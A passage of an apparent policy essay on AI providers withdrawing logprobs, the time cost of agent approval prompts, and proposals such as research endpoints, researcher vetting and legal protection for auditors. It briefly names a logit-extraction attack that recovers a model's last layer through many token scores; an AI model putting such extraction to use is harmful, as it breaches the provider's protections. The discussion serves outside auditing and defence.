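The comparison with platform data may not hold for AI models. Releasing platform data mainly endangers users' privacy, because the data mostly describe what users did, while logprobs and activations can reveal the provider's design. Researchers studying past posts can also wait for a regulator's decision more easily than those testing a model that the provider may replace within months.

### Time spent on approval prompts

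Users rarely lose tools altogether under opt-in, so the main burden is having to stop and approve actions. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would lose about 13 minutes. If a sandbox removed 84% of the prompts, as Anthropic's did in internal use, the loss would fall to about two minutes.

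Yan's participants read plain descriptions in a simulation, and technical commands may take longer to understand. Waiting for someone who is away probably delays an agent more than the reading does, but neither Yan nor Anthropic measured that wait.

### Ways to lower the cost

Providers could prevent some of the damage with very little effort by giving notice before they remove a feature. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer described classifier code that had worked until the day Google's API began rejecting its requests. The models were previews, so the developer had less reason to expect stability, but even a few weeks' warning would have given them time to test a replacement.

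The developer would need that time because it can't assume that a threshold for one kind of confidence score will work for another. Kim and Kang found that the average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.15 to 0.73 when they changed the text before the answer. A company that forwards every answer scoring below 0.9 to staff would have to run the old and new methods side by side and choose a new threshold.

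A provider can also keep an older version running unchanged, with logprobs, after it removes them from newer models. This protects existing products and lets researchers repeat earlier experiments, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to study the newest model. Users also have to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model behind a fixed version name. The provider could give them more reason to by publishing a dated list of changes to the model, its system message and its servers, like the changelog that confirmed the Together AI switch.

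Providers should also avoid making outside checks more expensive by accident. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun requiring at least 16 output tokens per GPT-4.1 request made through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. At the prices in their study, this would raise the yearly cost of tracking one model's logprobs from $0.14 to about $1.70. That is still cheap, but it adds up for someone monitoring hundreds of models.

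Researchers could get more from a separate endpoint designed for measurement. O'Reilly's essay proposed an advanced endpoint for developers and noted that even 20 logprobs are often too few for a classifier with many categories. A research version could let the caller supply a question and a few possible answers, then return the probability of each answer. This would suit multiple-choice benchmarks and the test of agents' choices better than a list of the most likely tokens.

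Such an endpoint would need limits, because a caller who could score any token could collect the logits that reveal the model's last layer. That attack requires thousands of scores per prompt, while a multiple-choice question needs only about four, so the provider could set a limit far below what an attacker needs. It could also vet heavy users in case they split the attack among several accounts.

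If a provider vets researchers, it should let them correct a mistake, submit another document and appeal to a person. Accepting confirmation from a university or employer instead of a particular ID would help people whose documents the system can't read. Independent researchers need another route, such as references or a small trial quota. If the provider published how many applicants it refuses and how long they usually wait, others could see whether the process works.

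Researchers also need some protection from the provider. Someone checking for a substituted model may send thousands of odd, repetitive requests, which can look like an attempt to copy the model. A provider could promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules or close their accounts. The rules could require researchers to stay within a query limit, avoid other people's data and report security flaws privately before publication. But the provider could easily withdraw a promise made in its own terms, so a law protecting good-faith testing would be more dependable, especially for researchers whose results embarrass the provider.
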